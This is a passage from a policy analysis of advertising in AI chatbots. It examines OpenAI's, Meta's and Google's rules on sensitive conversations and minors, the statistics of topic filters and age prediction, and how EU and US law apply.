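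- **A placement rule** is a promise about which conversations an ad may appear beside. It could keep ads out of Monday's chat but would do nothing about Thursday's.
- **A data-use rule** is a promise about which information a company may use to choose ads, wherever they appear. It could stop the system from using the unpaid rent to pick the ad under the recipe.
- **An advertiser rule** is a promise about which products and businesses may advertise. It could keep high-interest lenders out of ChatGPT on both days, but the system could still use the unpaid rent to pick an ad for a credit card.

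A company can keep any one of these promises without making the other two. OpenAI has published detailed placement and advertiser rules, while Meta's main promise about its chatbot is a data-use rule.

### OpenAI's policy of November 2026

OpenAI's *Ad policies*, last updated on 20 November 2026, keeps ads out of two groups of conversations. "Brand-unsafe" conversations could embarrass an advertiser, such as chats about terrorism, piracy, gambling or vaping. "Sensitive user contexts" are conversations in which the user may be vulnerable, and they include:

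- unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, for instance when it displaces human support;
- a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, or significant mental distress in a particular person;
- grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, unstable housing, urgent legal trouble and serious financial hardship.

The list covers most of the situations that worry critics, though its scope depends heavily on the meaning of words such as "sensitive", "significant" and "serious". It clearly covers someone about to lose their home but may not cover someone who asks how to make $40 last until Friday. It is also unclear whether a month of bad sleep counts as a sensitive health condition.

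OpenAI says it considers what a conversation is about, whether that subject is central, and whether the user discloses a sensitive personal situation. It adds that "a passing reference alone does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible." A user who asks for easy dinners and mentions that they haven't felt like cooking since their father died could get an ad for a meal kit. That ad might well be useful, and a rule against ads in any chat containing a sad sentence would exclude a great many chats.

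Some subjects that EU law treats as special category data aren't clearly covered by the list. Religion and sexual orientation could fall under "contentious social, cultural, or identity issues", but a question about preparing for a baptism isn't contentious. The entry on politics covers advocacy and campaigning, so it may not cover a question about how an election works.

OpenAI's advertiser rules ban ads for gambling, alcohol, tobacco, recreational drugs, dating apps and political causes. Health and financial companies need OpenAI's approval, which it gives case by case and mostly in the United States. It may approve health products such as dietary supplements, health insurance and minimally invasive cosmetic procedures, and financial products such as credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. OpenAI refuses health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions",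 but an approved cosmetic clinic with an honest ad could still reach someone who has told ChatGPT they hate their nose.

OpenAI lets personal lenders apply to advertise, but a charity that offers free debt advice probably can't. Its rules ban ads for credit repair, debt settlement and "debt assistance services", probably because some of these businesses charge desperate people for very little help. They also ban ads from government bodies, including public service announcements. Budgeting apps can advertise if they don't promote financial products.

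### How the rules changed during 2026

When OpenAI announced its ad plans in January, it pledged to keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) questioned whether such voluntary safeguards would hold once advertising became central to the company's business. OpenAI began loosening its rules within three months.

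When OpenAI launched its ad test in February, it kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics" and excluded all advertisers in dating, health, financial services and politics, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. In May, it opened the test more widely to financial brands, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. Most of the other dates come from OpenAI's own list of revisions.

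| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| February | No ads near health, mental health or politics; no health or financial advertisers |
| April | OpenAI stops blocking ads by default beside medical, legal and financial advice |
| May | More financial brands join the test |
| July | OpenAI specifies which health and financial products it may approve, and in which countries |
| August | Licensed American lawyers can advertise |
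| November | OpenAI gives more detail on sensitive conversations and on its standards for advertisers |

The April change probably matters most. In February, OpenAI's stated policy barred ads beside any question about health. Since April, an ad can appear beside a request for medical advice unless the conversation reveals something sensitive about a person. A good argument for the change is that an ad for sunscreen beside a question about sunburn does little harm. But the new rule is harder to apply, because software can recognise a medical subject more easily than it can recognise a vulnerable person.

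OpenAI had given some warning in February, when it said it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature". AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were* noted that OpenAI didn't explain what responsible advertising on these subjects would involve. The changes partly confirm Hitzig's prediction that OpenAI would follow its principles at first and later come under pressure to weaken them. However, the company still promises to keep ads away from personal health problems and mental distress.

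Users could easily have missed all this. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out in August that OpenAI had updated its February announcement three times, to report results and add new countries, without correcting the old sentence about regulated topics. The article soon went out of date too, because it described ads for legal services as banned and OpenAI allowed them later that month.

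### Memories from sensitive conversations

*Ad policies* has sections on placement, ad content, advertisers and review, but none on which information OpenAI may use to choose an ad. OpenAI explains on its help page for users that when personalisation and memory are both on, ChatGPT may draw on stored memories and "reference recent chats when selecting an ad". On the same page, OpenAI promises that ads will not appear near sensitive topics, but it does not rule out choosing ads based on memories from sensitive chats. Its privacy policy lists past chats and memory as signals without describing them further, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*.

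If a user has told the chatbot about unpaid rent and then asks for a soup recipe, none of these published rules would stop the unpaid rent from influencing the ad under the recipe. OpenAI's promise to keep sensitive information from advertisers wouldn't prevent this, because OpenAI's own system chooses the ad.

The closest thing to a data-use rule is a spoken statement by an OpenAI executive, Asad Awan. On the day the test began, he explained in the OpenAI Podcast's *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) how users can limit the use of their past chats, and added, "Of course, sensitive chats, those are never used." He later said that OpenAI would filter out conversations on subjects such as health and politics and would not use that data for "even matching ads".

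That is a clear promise from someone in a position to know, and if OpenAI keeps it, a chat on Monday can't affect an ad on Thursday. But Awan made the promise two months before the company relaxed its rules on medical and financial advice, and the November policy doesn't include it. American consumer law may give such statements some force, but an ordinary user is unlikely to find a remark in the middle of a podcast or to know whether it still applies.

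Even if a company kept the promise, sensitive facts could still influence ad targeting. Awan spoke of chats, but ChatGPT's newer memory combines many chats into a general picture of the user. A memory that someone "prefers very cheap meals" might come partly from the conversation about rent and partly from a shopping list. To keep the sensitive chat out of advertising, OpenAI would have to track which conversations contributed to each memory, and it has not said whether it does.

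The promise may also not cover sensitive facts that users mention in passing. The request for easy dinners may not count as a sensitive chat, but ChatGPT could remember from it that the user's father has died. Under the placement rule, the remark is too minor to block an ad that day, but once stored as a memory, it could influence ads for months.

Awan's own standard suggests that OpenAI should close these gaps. He described a user who buys something from a very good ad and then wonders whether their phone's microphone was on. He said OpenAI would consider that a failure because it ranks users' trust above the ad's usefulness, and both above revenue. An ad based on a conversation about eviction would surely fail the same test. OpenAI could add one sentence to its policy ruling out the use of sensitive conversations, and any memories drawn from them, to choose ads.

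Until then, the advertiser rules provide some protection. A person who has told ChatGPT about a gambling problem shouldn't get an ad for a betting site, because OpenAI doesn't accept betting ads. This protection doesn't depend on what the system has stored or on software interpreting the conversation correctly. It is weaker for debt and body image, because OpenAI may approve lenders and cosmetic clinics as advertisers.

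### Meta's excluded topics

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to personalise content and ads on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect that December, though not at first in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later gets ads for hiking boots.

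Meta also said it would not use the following topics to show people ads: religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership.

This rule covers the situation that OpenAI's published policy leaves open. Under Meta's promise, if someone asks Meta AI about a lump in their breast, the company won't use that topic to target an ad on Instagram the following week. A rule about where ads can appear would be little help here, because the ad would be in a different app from the conversation.

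The weakness of Meta's rule is that its list of sensitive topics omits debt, grief, loneliness, divorce and unemployment. The list closely follows the EU's categories of specially protected data, and EU lawmakers were mainly concerned with facts that could expose people to discrimination. Meta presented its topics as examples and may keep others out of ad targeting too, but a person who tells Meta AI about missed mortgage payments has no clear protection. OpenAI would at least try to keep ads away from that conversation.

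It is also unclear what excluding a topic means in practice. Suppose someone with coeliac disease, who can't safely eat gluten, asks Meta AI to find a gluten-free bakery. Meta could discard the disease as a health topic but keep an interest in gluten-free food, which would give its ad system almost the same information. Meta didn't explain in its announcement how it would handle such cases.

### Other companies and Anthropic's alternative

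Ads can appear around and sometimes inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compares companies' official positions as of May 2026. Google chooses these ads with its usual auction and signals. Its general privacy policy has long ruled out personalising ads by sensitive categories such as health, race, religion or sexual orientation. When Google announced ads for AI Mode, its more conversational search service, it left out healthcare, according to IQVIA's *AI advertising is coming to healthcare* (2026).

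In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans to put ads in its Gemini chatbot app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Microsoft keeps the ads in Copilot separate from the chatbot's answers, but that promise is meant to keep the answers honest and doesn't protect sensitive conversations from being used to target ads. In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in the answers of Grok, his company xAI's chatbot.

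| Company | Where ads appear | Main promise on sensitive topics | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Below ChatGPT's answers | No ads beside sensitive conversations; limits on health and financial advertisers | Placement and advertiser |
| Meta | On Facebook, Instagram and its other apps | No use of health, religion, politics and four other listed topics | Data-use |
| Google | AI Overviews and AI Mode | No personalisation by health, race, religion or sexual orientation; healthcare left out when AI Mode ads began | Data-use and placement |
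| Microsoft | Beside Copilot's answers | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Planned for Grok's answers in 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic took a simpler approach in 2026 and promised to keep Claude free of ads. The promise rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that the user didn't ask for. AiNews' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* reports Anthropic's view that advertising has its place, but not in conversations that often involve sensitive subjects or long reasoning.

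A ban on ads doesn't require anyone to define a sensitive topic or build software to detect one. It is also easy to check, since a single ad in Claude would break it. But Anthropic has to find another way to pay for free users, which OpenAI says it does with ads. Anthropic could also change its mind, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did after calling ads a last resort. And the pledge covers only ads, so Claude can still store what people tell it.

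### How a topic filter fails

A company that shows ads needs software to decide which conversations are sensitive. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asked how a language model could do this reliably across billions of highly personal questions. This is harder than in search, because a person who would type "bankruptcy lawyer" into a search engine might never use the word "bankruptcy" in a conversation.

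People often describe trouble indirectly. "The house is so quiet now" could refer to a death, a divorce or a child leaving for university. A model can often work out which from the rest of the chat, but the ad system may already have shown an ad by the time the user explains.

Many conversations also mix subjects. Someone might ask for a week of low-potassium meals because their husband has started dialysis, then spend twenty messages on recipes. Most of the chat is about cooking, but a serious illness is the reason for every recipe. Under OpenAI's test of whether a subject is "central", the illness could reasonably be judged central or not.

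Sensitive topics are hardest to filter out when no single question reveals them. A user might ask about sugar-free snacks one day, seamless socks the next and tingling feet a week later. Together, these questions suggest diabetes. A filter that checks one conversation at a time could pass all three, while an ad system that uses past chats might learn that people with this combination of interests click on ads for glucose monitors. The system would then have identified people who probably have diabetes, even though no one had labelled them that way.

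Even an excellent filter will sometimes make decisions that reasonable people dispute. The human labellers in Dash and colleagues' study sometimes disagreed about which ChatGPT memories contained private information, and it is probably no easier to judge which information is sensitive.

Awan said on the podcast that he had never seen "such high precision" in any product he had worked on. In machine learning, precision is the share of conversations marked as sensitive that really are sensitive, and recall is the share of all sensitive conversations that the filter catches. A filter that marked only the most obvious half of sensitive chats could have perfect precision and still miss the other half. Awan may have been using the word loosely, but OpenAI has published neither figure.

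A very accurate filter can still make many mistakes. Suppose people have 100 million sensitive exchanges with a chatbot and its filter catches 98% of them. It misses the other 2 million, and if ads appear on a quarter of those, 500,000 sensitive exchanges carry ads. These numbers are invented, but the ad rate is close to one that researchers have measured on shopping-related questions.

### The cost of a stricter filter

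The company could set its filter to block a conversation if there is even a small chance that it is sensitive. The filter would then miss fewer sensitive exchanges but also block more ordinary ones. To extend the example, suppose there are also 1.9 billion ordinary exchanges, and the stricter setting raises the share of them wrongly blocked from 1% to 5%.

| | Original filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
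| Sensitive exchanges caught | 98% | 99.5% |
| Ads beside sensitive exchanges | 500,000 | 125,000 |
| Ordinary exchanges wrongly blocked | 19 million | 95 million |
| Ads lost on ordinary exchanges | 4.75 million | 23.75 million |

The stricter filter prevents 375,000 misplaced ads but also blocks 19 million harmless ones, or about 51 for each misplaced ad it prevents. When SE Ranking, a company that sells marketing software, ran its own ads in ChatGPT, people clicked on 1.3% of them. At that rate and $3 a click, each ad earns about 4 cents. Blocking the 19 million harmless ads would cost the platform about $740,000, or roughly $2 for each misplaced ad prevented.

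The real trade-off could be much worse, because the error rates are guesses and the last few sensitive conversations may be very hard to catch. But the calculation shows why the number of blocked ads is a poor measure of the cost. If OpenAI's decisions follow Awan's ranking of trust above revenue, the company should accept losing a fairly large number of ads.

A stricter filter would also have drawbacks for users. It would hide useful ads from people not involved in a sensitive situation, and the lost ad revenue could lead to lower limits on the free plan. Someone with a chronic illness might mention it so often that they rarely see ads, which many people would welcome.

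The company could also set different thresholds for different ads. It could allow a grocery ad when the filter gives a fairly high probability that a chat is harmless, but require a much higher probability before showing an ad for a loan or a cosmetic procedure. Most advertisers would lose nothing, and the protection would be strongest where a mistake could do the most damage. OpenAI says restricted categories may need extra safeguards, but its examples, advertiser verification and manual review, check the advertiser and its ads rather than the user's chat.

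### What studies of delivered ads show

Outside researchers can't examine OpenAI's filter directly, but they can enter prompts and record which ads appear. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports SE Ranking's test of 50,006 American prompts, divided into 20 subject areas and collected on 23 July 2026. Ads appeared on 25.9% of them.

To find ads that didn't fit, the company turned each prompt, ad and answer into an embedding and measured how similar they were. It counted an ad as off-topic if it was no closer to its real prompt than ads typically were to randomly paired prompts. By this measure, 14.35% of all ads were off-topic, but the share varied widely between subjects.

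| Subject | Prompts with an ad | Ads that were off-topic |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 28.7% | 5% |
| News and politics | 28.8% | 54.2% |
| Relationships | 12.8% | 51.1% |
| All subjects | 25.9% | 14.35% |

The healthcare and politics figures probably don't show a serious breach of OpenAI's promises. Deda studied commercial prompts, the sort people type when they want to buy something, and many of those under news and politics were about newspaper subscriptions. One request for a subscription to a New Jersey paper produced an ad for a Texas electricity company. Search Engine Journal noted that Deda didn't publish its list of prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether any resembled the personal conversations that the placement rule protects.

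Relationships are a similar case. A prompt asking for the best dating apps for a serious relationship brought up an ad for Quince, which sells clothes and jewellery. Deda suggests that the matching system relies on loose associations, or that some ads have too few suitable conversations to appear in. OpenAI's ban on ads for dating apps may also be a reason. The ban excludes the businesses most relevant to the question, but it still allows other companies' ads to appear in conversations about dating.

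Off-topic ads also make outside checks harder, because someone who knows only the prompt and the ad can't tell whether an irrelevant ad was based on a memory or was just a poor match. There is no sign that memory explains SE Ranking's results.

The study also found that ChatGPT placed ads on healthcare prompts more than ten times as often as Google's AI Mode, where the rate was 2.6%. The comparison gives only a rough idea of Google's greater caution. SE Ranking gathered the two sets of results 23 days apart, and Search Engine Journal notes that SE Ranking originally chose the AI Mode keywords because they triggered text ads on Google. SE Ranking also sells a tool for tracking these ads, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

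*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an October 2026 article by Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa for the Brookings Institution, discusses a large academic study of ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans, including who gets them. The study appears to be *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which the three published in August with Ro Encarnación. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated users from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations, based on 335 prompts, and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

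Accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds of getting one were about 2% lower for each additional $1,000 in median household income. If that pattern held across all income levels, an account from a neighbourhood with a median income $30,000 higher would have about 45% lower odds. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but they warned that their sample was too small to rule one out.

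The study can't show why the results differed by income. Advertisers might have targeted certain areas, or the accounts' conversations might have differed in ways that attracted more ads. The result also doesn't show that OpenAI broke a rule, because its policy on financial hardship applies to what people say in a conversation, not to whether they live in a poor neighbourhood. But it does suggest that people with less money may get more ads even if the topic filter works perfectly. The findings reported in Communicate Online don't include a test of sensitive conversations.

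Neither study therefore measures how well OpenAI keeps its promises on sensitive topics. The placement rule would be fairly easy to test directly. In the invented example, ads appeared on 0.5% of sensitive exchanges. If researchers held 600 realistic conversations about grief, illness and debt and saw no ads, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate for such conversations was below 0.5%.

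Testing the use of memory would take more work. Researchers could create pairs of matching accounts and use one account in each pair to discuss an illness or an unpaid debt. Some days later, they would use both accounts to ask the same harmless questions, such as how to make soup. If the accounts used for the sensitive chats got noticeably different ads across many pairs, OpenAI's system would be using something from those chats. Researchers could also check the list of ad topics that ChatGPT lets users view, where a topic such as "personal loans" should not appear after a conversation about the rent.

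## Keeping minors out of ad targeting

A filter for sensitive topics has to judge every conversation, whereas a rule about minors depends only on the user's age. But companies rarely know a user's age for certain, since a 14-year-old can type any birth year when opening an account. Two-thirds of 9- to 17-year-olds have tried a chatbot, and 40% mention ChatGPT, according to survey figures in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families.

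### What OpenAI, Google and Meta promise

The strongest promise a company can make is to show under-18s no ads at all. A weaker promise allows ads but not personalised ones, so a teenager who asks about running shoes could still get an ad for them. The narrowest promise is not to use minors' chats to choose ads.

| Company | Ads for under-18s | Personalised ads | Use of minors' chats for ads |
|---|---|---|---|
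| OpenAI | None on accounts it identifies as under 18 | None | None while it treats the user as a minor |
| Google | Yes, but not for some products | No | No explicit promise about chats; the ban on personalisation should cover past ones |
| Meta | Yes, but not for some products | Age and location only | Ruled out by a 2023 promise, if that still applies |

OpenAI has no separate list of products that advertisers can't promote to minors, because in theory no minor with an account sees an ad. But a 15-year-old whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult could see any ad it allows for adults, such as one for a cosmetic procedure, a personal loan or an R-rated film (if the ad itself isn't explicit).

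OpenAI's promise also ends at 18, when the account moves to the adult version and ads can begin. Neither its help page on ads nor its ad policy exempts chats and memories from before that birthday. If someone told ChatGPT at 16 that they hated their body, only the general rules about sensitive topics would apply, and those don't clearly stop OpenAI from using such a memory.

Google shows ads to teenagers, but under its *Ad-serving protections for teens* it turns off personalisation for users under 18 who are old enough to consent to data processing without a parent. It also blocks ads for weight loss, cosmetic procedures, supplements, dating and gambling, among other things. Google applies these product limits on YouTube and to ads it places on other websites, and plans to extend them to more of its services. The policy doesn't name Search, where AI Overviews could carry ads in 12 countries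 by December 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Overviews To More Countries* (2025). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Google Search* notes that children can reach these summaries without any age check specific to AI.

Meta's position is the hardest to work out. In *Continuing to Create Age-Appropriate Ad Experiences for Teens* (2023), Meta promised that "age and location will be the only information about a teen" it used to show them ads. Taken literally, that rules out using their chats. But Meta (2025) did not mention teenagers when it announced that conversations with its chatbot would help to personalise ads. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the strict content settings on teenagers' Instagram accounts also apply to AI, but those settings concern what teenagers see, not how Meta chooses their ads.

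The 2023 promise probably still holds, because Meta didn't withdraw it in the later announcement. But Meta should explicitly confirm this, given the leaked Facebook document about teenagers' moods.

Even then, the promise would cover only ads, but Meta also uses conversations with its chatbot to choose which posts and videos to recommend. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, supervising parents can see up to ten topics from the past week, so Meta already sorts teenagers' chats by subject. If Meta also uses those chats for recommendations, a girl who asks about acne could get more videos from skincare influencers, including some paid by brands.

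### How OpenAI estimates a user's age

OpenAI treats anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 as a teenager. For everyone else, it relies on software that looks for signs that the user is young. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists these signs as the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use it and how long the account has existed. The software also considers the user's stated age, but its prediction can override it. An adult could be mistaken for a teenager, for example a maths teacher with a new account who is inactive during school hours and asks about quadratic equations in the afternoon.

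If the software flags a user as possibly under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, a version it launched in August 2026. The account keeps working but shows no ads, and ChatGPT limits violent or sexual roleplay and content about extreme dieting. OpenAI emails users who are moved from the adult version and invites them to prove their age.

Adults can prove their age through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or, in some cases, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and doesn't pass them to OpenAI, which receives only the result and age information such as a date of birth. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. Not every account has the option to verify, but users can also object by email. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in the teen version who felt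 that proving their age invaded their privacy.

The opposite mistake, in which OpenAI takes a teenager for an adult, is harder to correct because a parent can't verify the teenager's age for them. OpenAI advises parents to talk to their child about verifying it, but a 16-year-old who has just gained more features has little reason to agree.

To keep teenagers' conversations out of ad targeting, OpenAI first has to analyse conversations and habits, including those of adults, to work out who the teenagers are. This is profiling, even though its purpose is protective and its result is much cruder than an advertising profile. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Use Machine Learning To Determine Age For Ads & More* describes similar software at Google, which estimates the ages of signed-in Americans and turns off personalised ads for those it classifies as under 18.

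Asking every user for an ID would require less guesswork, but hundreds of millions of people would have to show documents or their faces to a company they may never have heard of. An adult who dislikes continuous analysis may prefer a single check with Persona. If OpenAI showed nobody ads, it wouldn't have to choose between age prediction and ID checks for advertising, but it also uses age prediction to decide who gets its safety restrictions.

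### How many people the software gets wrong

OpenAI's system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. This is the best available error rate, and it would mean 12 million misclassified minors among the roughly 100 million who use ChatGPT each week. The figure dates from early 2026, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the model, so the current rate may be lower. It is unclear whether the 12% includes teenagers who gave their real age.

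There is no comparable figure for adults whom OpenAI mistakes for minors, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion weekly users, 100 million of them under 18. A lenient setting misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 3% of the adults, while a strict one misses 5% and flags 10%.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors treated as adults | 12 million | 5 million |
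| Adults treated as minors | 27 million | 90 million |
| Share of accounts in the teen version that belong to adults | 23% | 49% |
| Overall accuracy | 96.1% | 90.5% |

The company could truthfully describe the lenient setting as 96% accurate while treating 12 million minors as adults. The strict setting protects 7 million more minors but has lower overall accuracy, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. Anyone judging such a system needs to know both how often it mistakes minors for adults and how often it mistakes adults for minors.

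The two mistakes also affect advertising differently. An adult in the teen version loses some features but sees no ads, while a minor in the adult version can get ads based on their chats. OpenAI loses ad revenue from the adult and may gain some from the minor, so it has a financial reason to prefer the lenient setting, although the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity is a reason to prefer the strict one. Not all 12 million minors would see ads, since some would be on ad-free plans or in countries where the ad programme hasn't started.

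### Common Sense Media's test

The Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment, published in October 2026, gives some reason to doubt that the software catches teenagers who lie about their age. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teen version. They also registered some accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of these accounts switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

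The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, largely because of failures in crisis support and parental alerts. Its summary doesn't report any test of ads, so the assessment isn't evidence that teenagers saw ads. But OpenAI's promise depends on recognising minors, and a minor's free account that stays in the adult version remains eligible for ads.

The test may have been too short to be fair. OpenAI uses account age as one of its signals, and new accounts provide little data. An age stated in a chat also may not be the user's, because people write fiction and ask questions on behalf of their children. Still, a user who repeatedly says they are 13 should at least prompt an age check.

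A direct test of whether teenagers are shown ads would be fairly cheap. Researchers could open free accounts registered to 16-year-olds and to 21-year-olds, plus a third group registered as adults but used as a teenager would use them, and ask all the accounts the same shopping questions. SE Ranking got ads on about a quarter of its commercial prompts, so a few hundred questions per group should be enough to reveal a serious failure.

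### Users who are not logged in

OpenAI's promise applies only to accounts, so it doesn't cover a teenager who uses ChatGPT without one. In April 2026, AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* described a woman who asked for help with her résumé while logged out. She got two ads in 10 to 15 minutes, one for the design tool Canva and one for JobCopilot. OpenAI's website still said that logged-out users wouldn't get ads during the first phase of testing, and the company declined to comment.

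OpenAI now acknowledges these ads and limits any with mature content to eligible logged-in users. A logged-out child can still see other ads. For example, a 12-year-old who asks how to get rid of spots could get an ad for face wash, although without an account the ad shouldn't be based on stored history.

Google's *Default Ads Treatment* also filters out sensitive categories of ads for signed-out users and users its systems indicate are under 18. In mid-2026, Google renamed the policy to make clear that the limits apply temporarily while it estimates someone's age. Search Engine Roundtable noticed that Google also dropped "shocking content" from the list of blocked categories.

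### The European ban and its gap

Article 28(2) of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" are minors. The European Commission's guidelines define a minor as anyone under 18. Contextual ads remain legal. The ban clearly applies to Instagram, which shares users' posts with the public, but may not apply to a private conversation with ChatGPT.

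The "reasonable certainty" test creates a problem for age prediction. Under the same article, platforms don't have to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor, so a company that never checks may never be certain, while one that does check could learn enough to trigger the ban. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) explain in *The DSA's Blind Spot* that European data protection authorities also warn companies not to use age-check data to profile minors more than strictly necessary.

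Some scholars claim that using information a person has volunteered isn't profiling. This matters for chatbots because it would let a platform use almost anything a 15-year-old had typed to target ads at them. Solarova and colleagues reject the claim because the GDPR defines profiling by what a company does with data, not by how it got the data. Their reading fits the legal text better, since a system that predicts an interest in diet products from a teenager's messages is evaluating that teenager, even if the teenager volunteered the information.

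The more serious gap is that, under the Digital Services Act, content counts as an ad only if someone pays the platform to promote it. If a cosmetics brand pays an influencer to praise a lipstick, TikTok isn't paid to promote the video, so the ban on profiling doesn't cover it.

In December 2025, the researchers created pairs of automated TikTok accounts in Germany. One account in each pair belonged to an invented 16- or 17-year-old and the other to an invented 20- or 21-year-old of the same gender and with the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). Each account spent a day liking and saving videos about its interest, then used TikTok for an hour a day for ten days. An AI model identified commercial content in 1,346 of the 7,095 videos that appeared.

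TikTok showed the teenagers far fewer paid ads than the adults, except in the beauty pair. The adult interested in fitness got 301 paid ads, while the teenager in that pair got none. But the teenagers' feeds included posts in which influencers or brands promoted products without paying TikTok, and these closely matched each teenager's interest.

| Teenager's interest | Paid ads that matched it | Influencer and brand posts that matched it | Posts on that topic shown to the other teenagers |
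|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 | 5 of 89 |
| Fitness | None shown | 40 of 45 | 10 of 192 |
| Gaming | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 | 0 of 193 |

Only 14 of the 237 influencer and brand posts carried TikTok's label for commercial content. For the teenager interested in beauty, 92% of such posts were about beauty, compared with 6% for the other two teenagers. This gap of 86 percentage points is about five times the gap in paid ads shown to the matching adult.

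Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok obeys the ban on profiled ads, but their evidence is only 28 paid ads shown to three teenage accounts. The finding about influencer posts is much stronger statistically, though it doesn't show that TikTok set out to aim hidden ads at children. The accounts had liked and saved dozens of beauty or gaming videos, so TikTok recommended more, and some of those were selling something. The adults' influencer posts matched their interests closely too. An ordinary recommendation system can target children with hidden ads without anyone intending it, and a ban limited to paid ads doesn't cover that.

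The AI model also had to infer which unlabelled posts were commercial, and a fan's enthusiastic post can look much like a paid promotion. When two researchers checked 113 videos by hand, they agreed with the model's classification of the ad type about 90% of the time. Mistakes at that rate couldn't explain differences as large as those in the table.

The researchers want EU law to define ads by their commercial purpose and to extend the profiling ban to all ads that meet that definition. They would also require platforms to detect unlabeled ads themselves. If Meta brings chat-based recommendations to Europe, these changes would bar it from using a teenager's question about acne to recommend a paid influencer's video.

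### American protection mostly stops at 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the main American law on children's data, requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to general services whose operators actually know that a user is under 13.

The Federal Trade Commission amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company now needs separate consent from a parent before it discloses a child's information to third parties, for example for targeted advertising, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. It also can't keep the information indefinitely. The separate consent requirement would do little to restrict a chatbot company that chooses ads itself and never passes the child's chats to anyone,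 although the company would still need a parent's consent to collect them.

OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, so an 11-year-old with an account has probably lied about their age. It is an open question under COPPA whether OpenAI "actually knows" the child's real age once the child mentions it in a chat that only software reads. The question wouldn't arise for the Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts, because COPPA doesn't cover anyone 13 or older.

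State chatbot laws mostly address dangers other than advertising. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's, in force since January 2026, adds duties towards users the operator knows are minors, including break reminders at least every three hours and measures against sexual content. Both laws focus on chatbots that can sustain something like a relationship, and they don't restrict advertising. Neither COPPA nor these two laws would prevent OpenAI from showing ads to 14-year-olds.

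## What European law allows

EU law restricts what companies can do with adults' conversations as well as children's. Three laws matter most for chatbot ads. The GDPR governs the use of personal data, the Digital Services Act governs online services and some of their advertising, and the AI Act bans a few uses of AI.

Suppose a user in France tells ChatGPT in March that she has depression, and ChatGPT stores this as a memory. In June she asks for ideas for a weekend away and gets an ad for a mood supplement, chosen partly because of that memory. OpenAI's European privacy policy already provides for ads that draw on past chats, but the company did not introduce such ads when it launched advertising in France.

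### Reusing a conversation under the GDPR

A company can use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases, and three of them could apply to a commercial chatbot. The user may have consented. The company may need the data to carry out its contract with the user, for example to answer a question. Or it may have a legitimate interest that the user's interests and rights do not override.

The contract covers OpenAI's reply in March but not the ad in June, because each purpose needs its own legal basis. The GDPR also bars a company from using data for a new purpose without consent or a specific law, unless that purpose is compatible with the original one. To judge compatibility, the company has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Most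 of these factors weigh against the supplement ad. The user mentioned her illness to get help, and she had little reason to expect a sales pitch three months later.

Health information also falls under Article 9, which bans the use of special category data unless an exception applies. For advertising, the only realistic exception is explicit consent. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius note in *What does the DSA mean for online advertising and adtech?* that ads based on profiling with such data already required this consent before the Digital Services Act. A legitimate interest, however strong, is not enough. The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" does not cover private chats.

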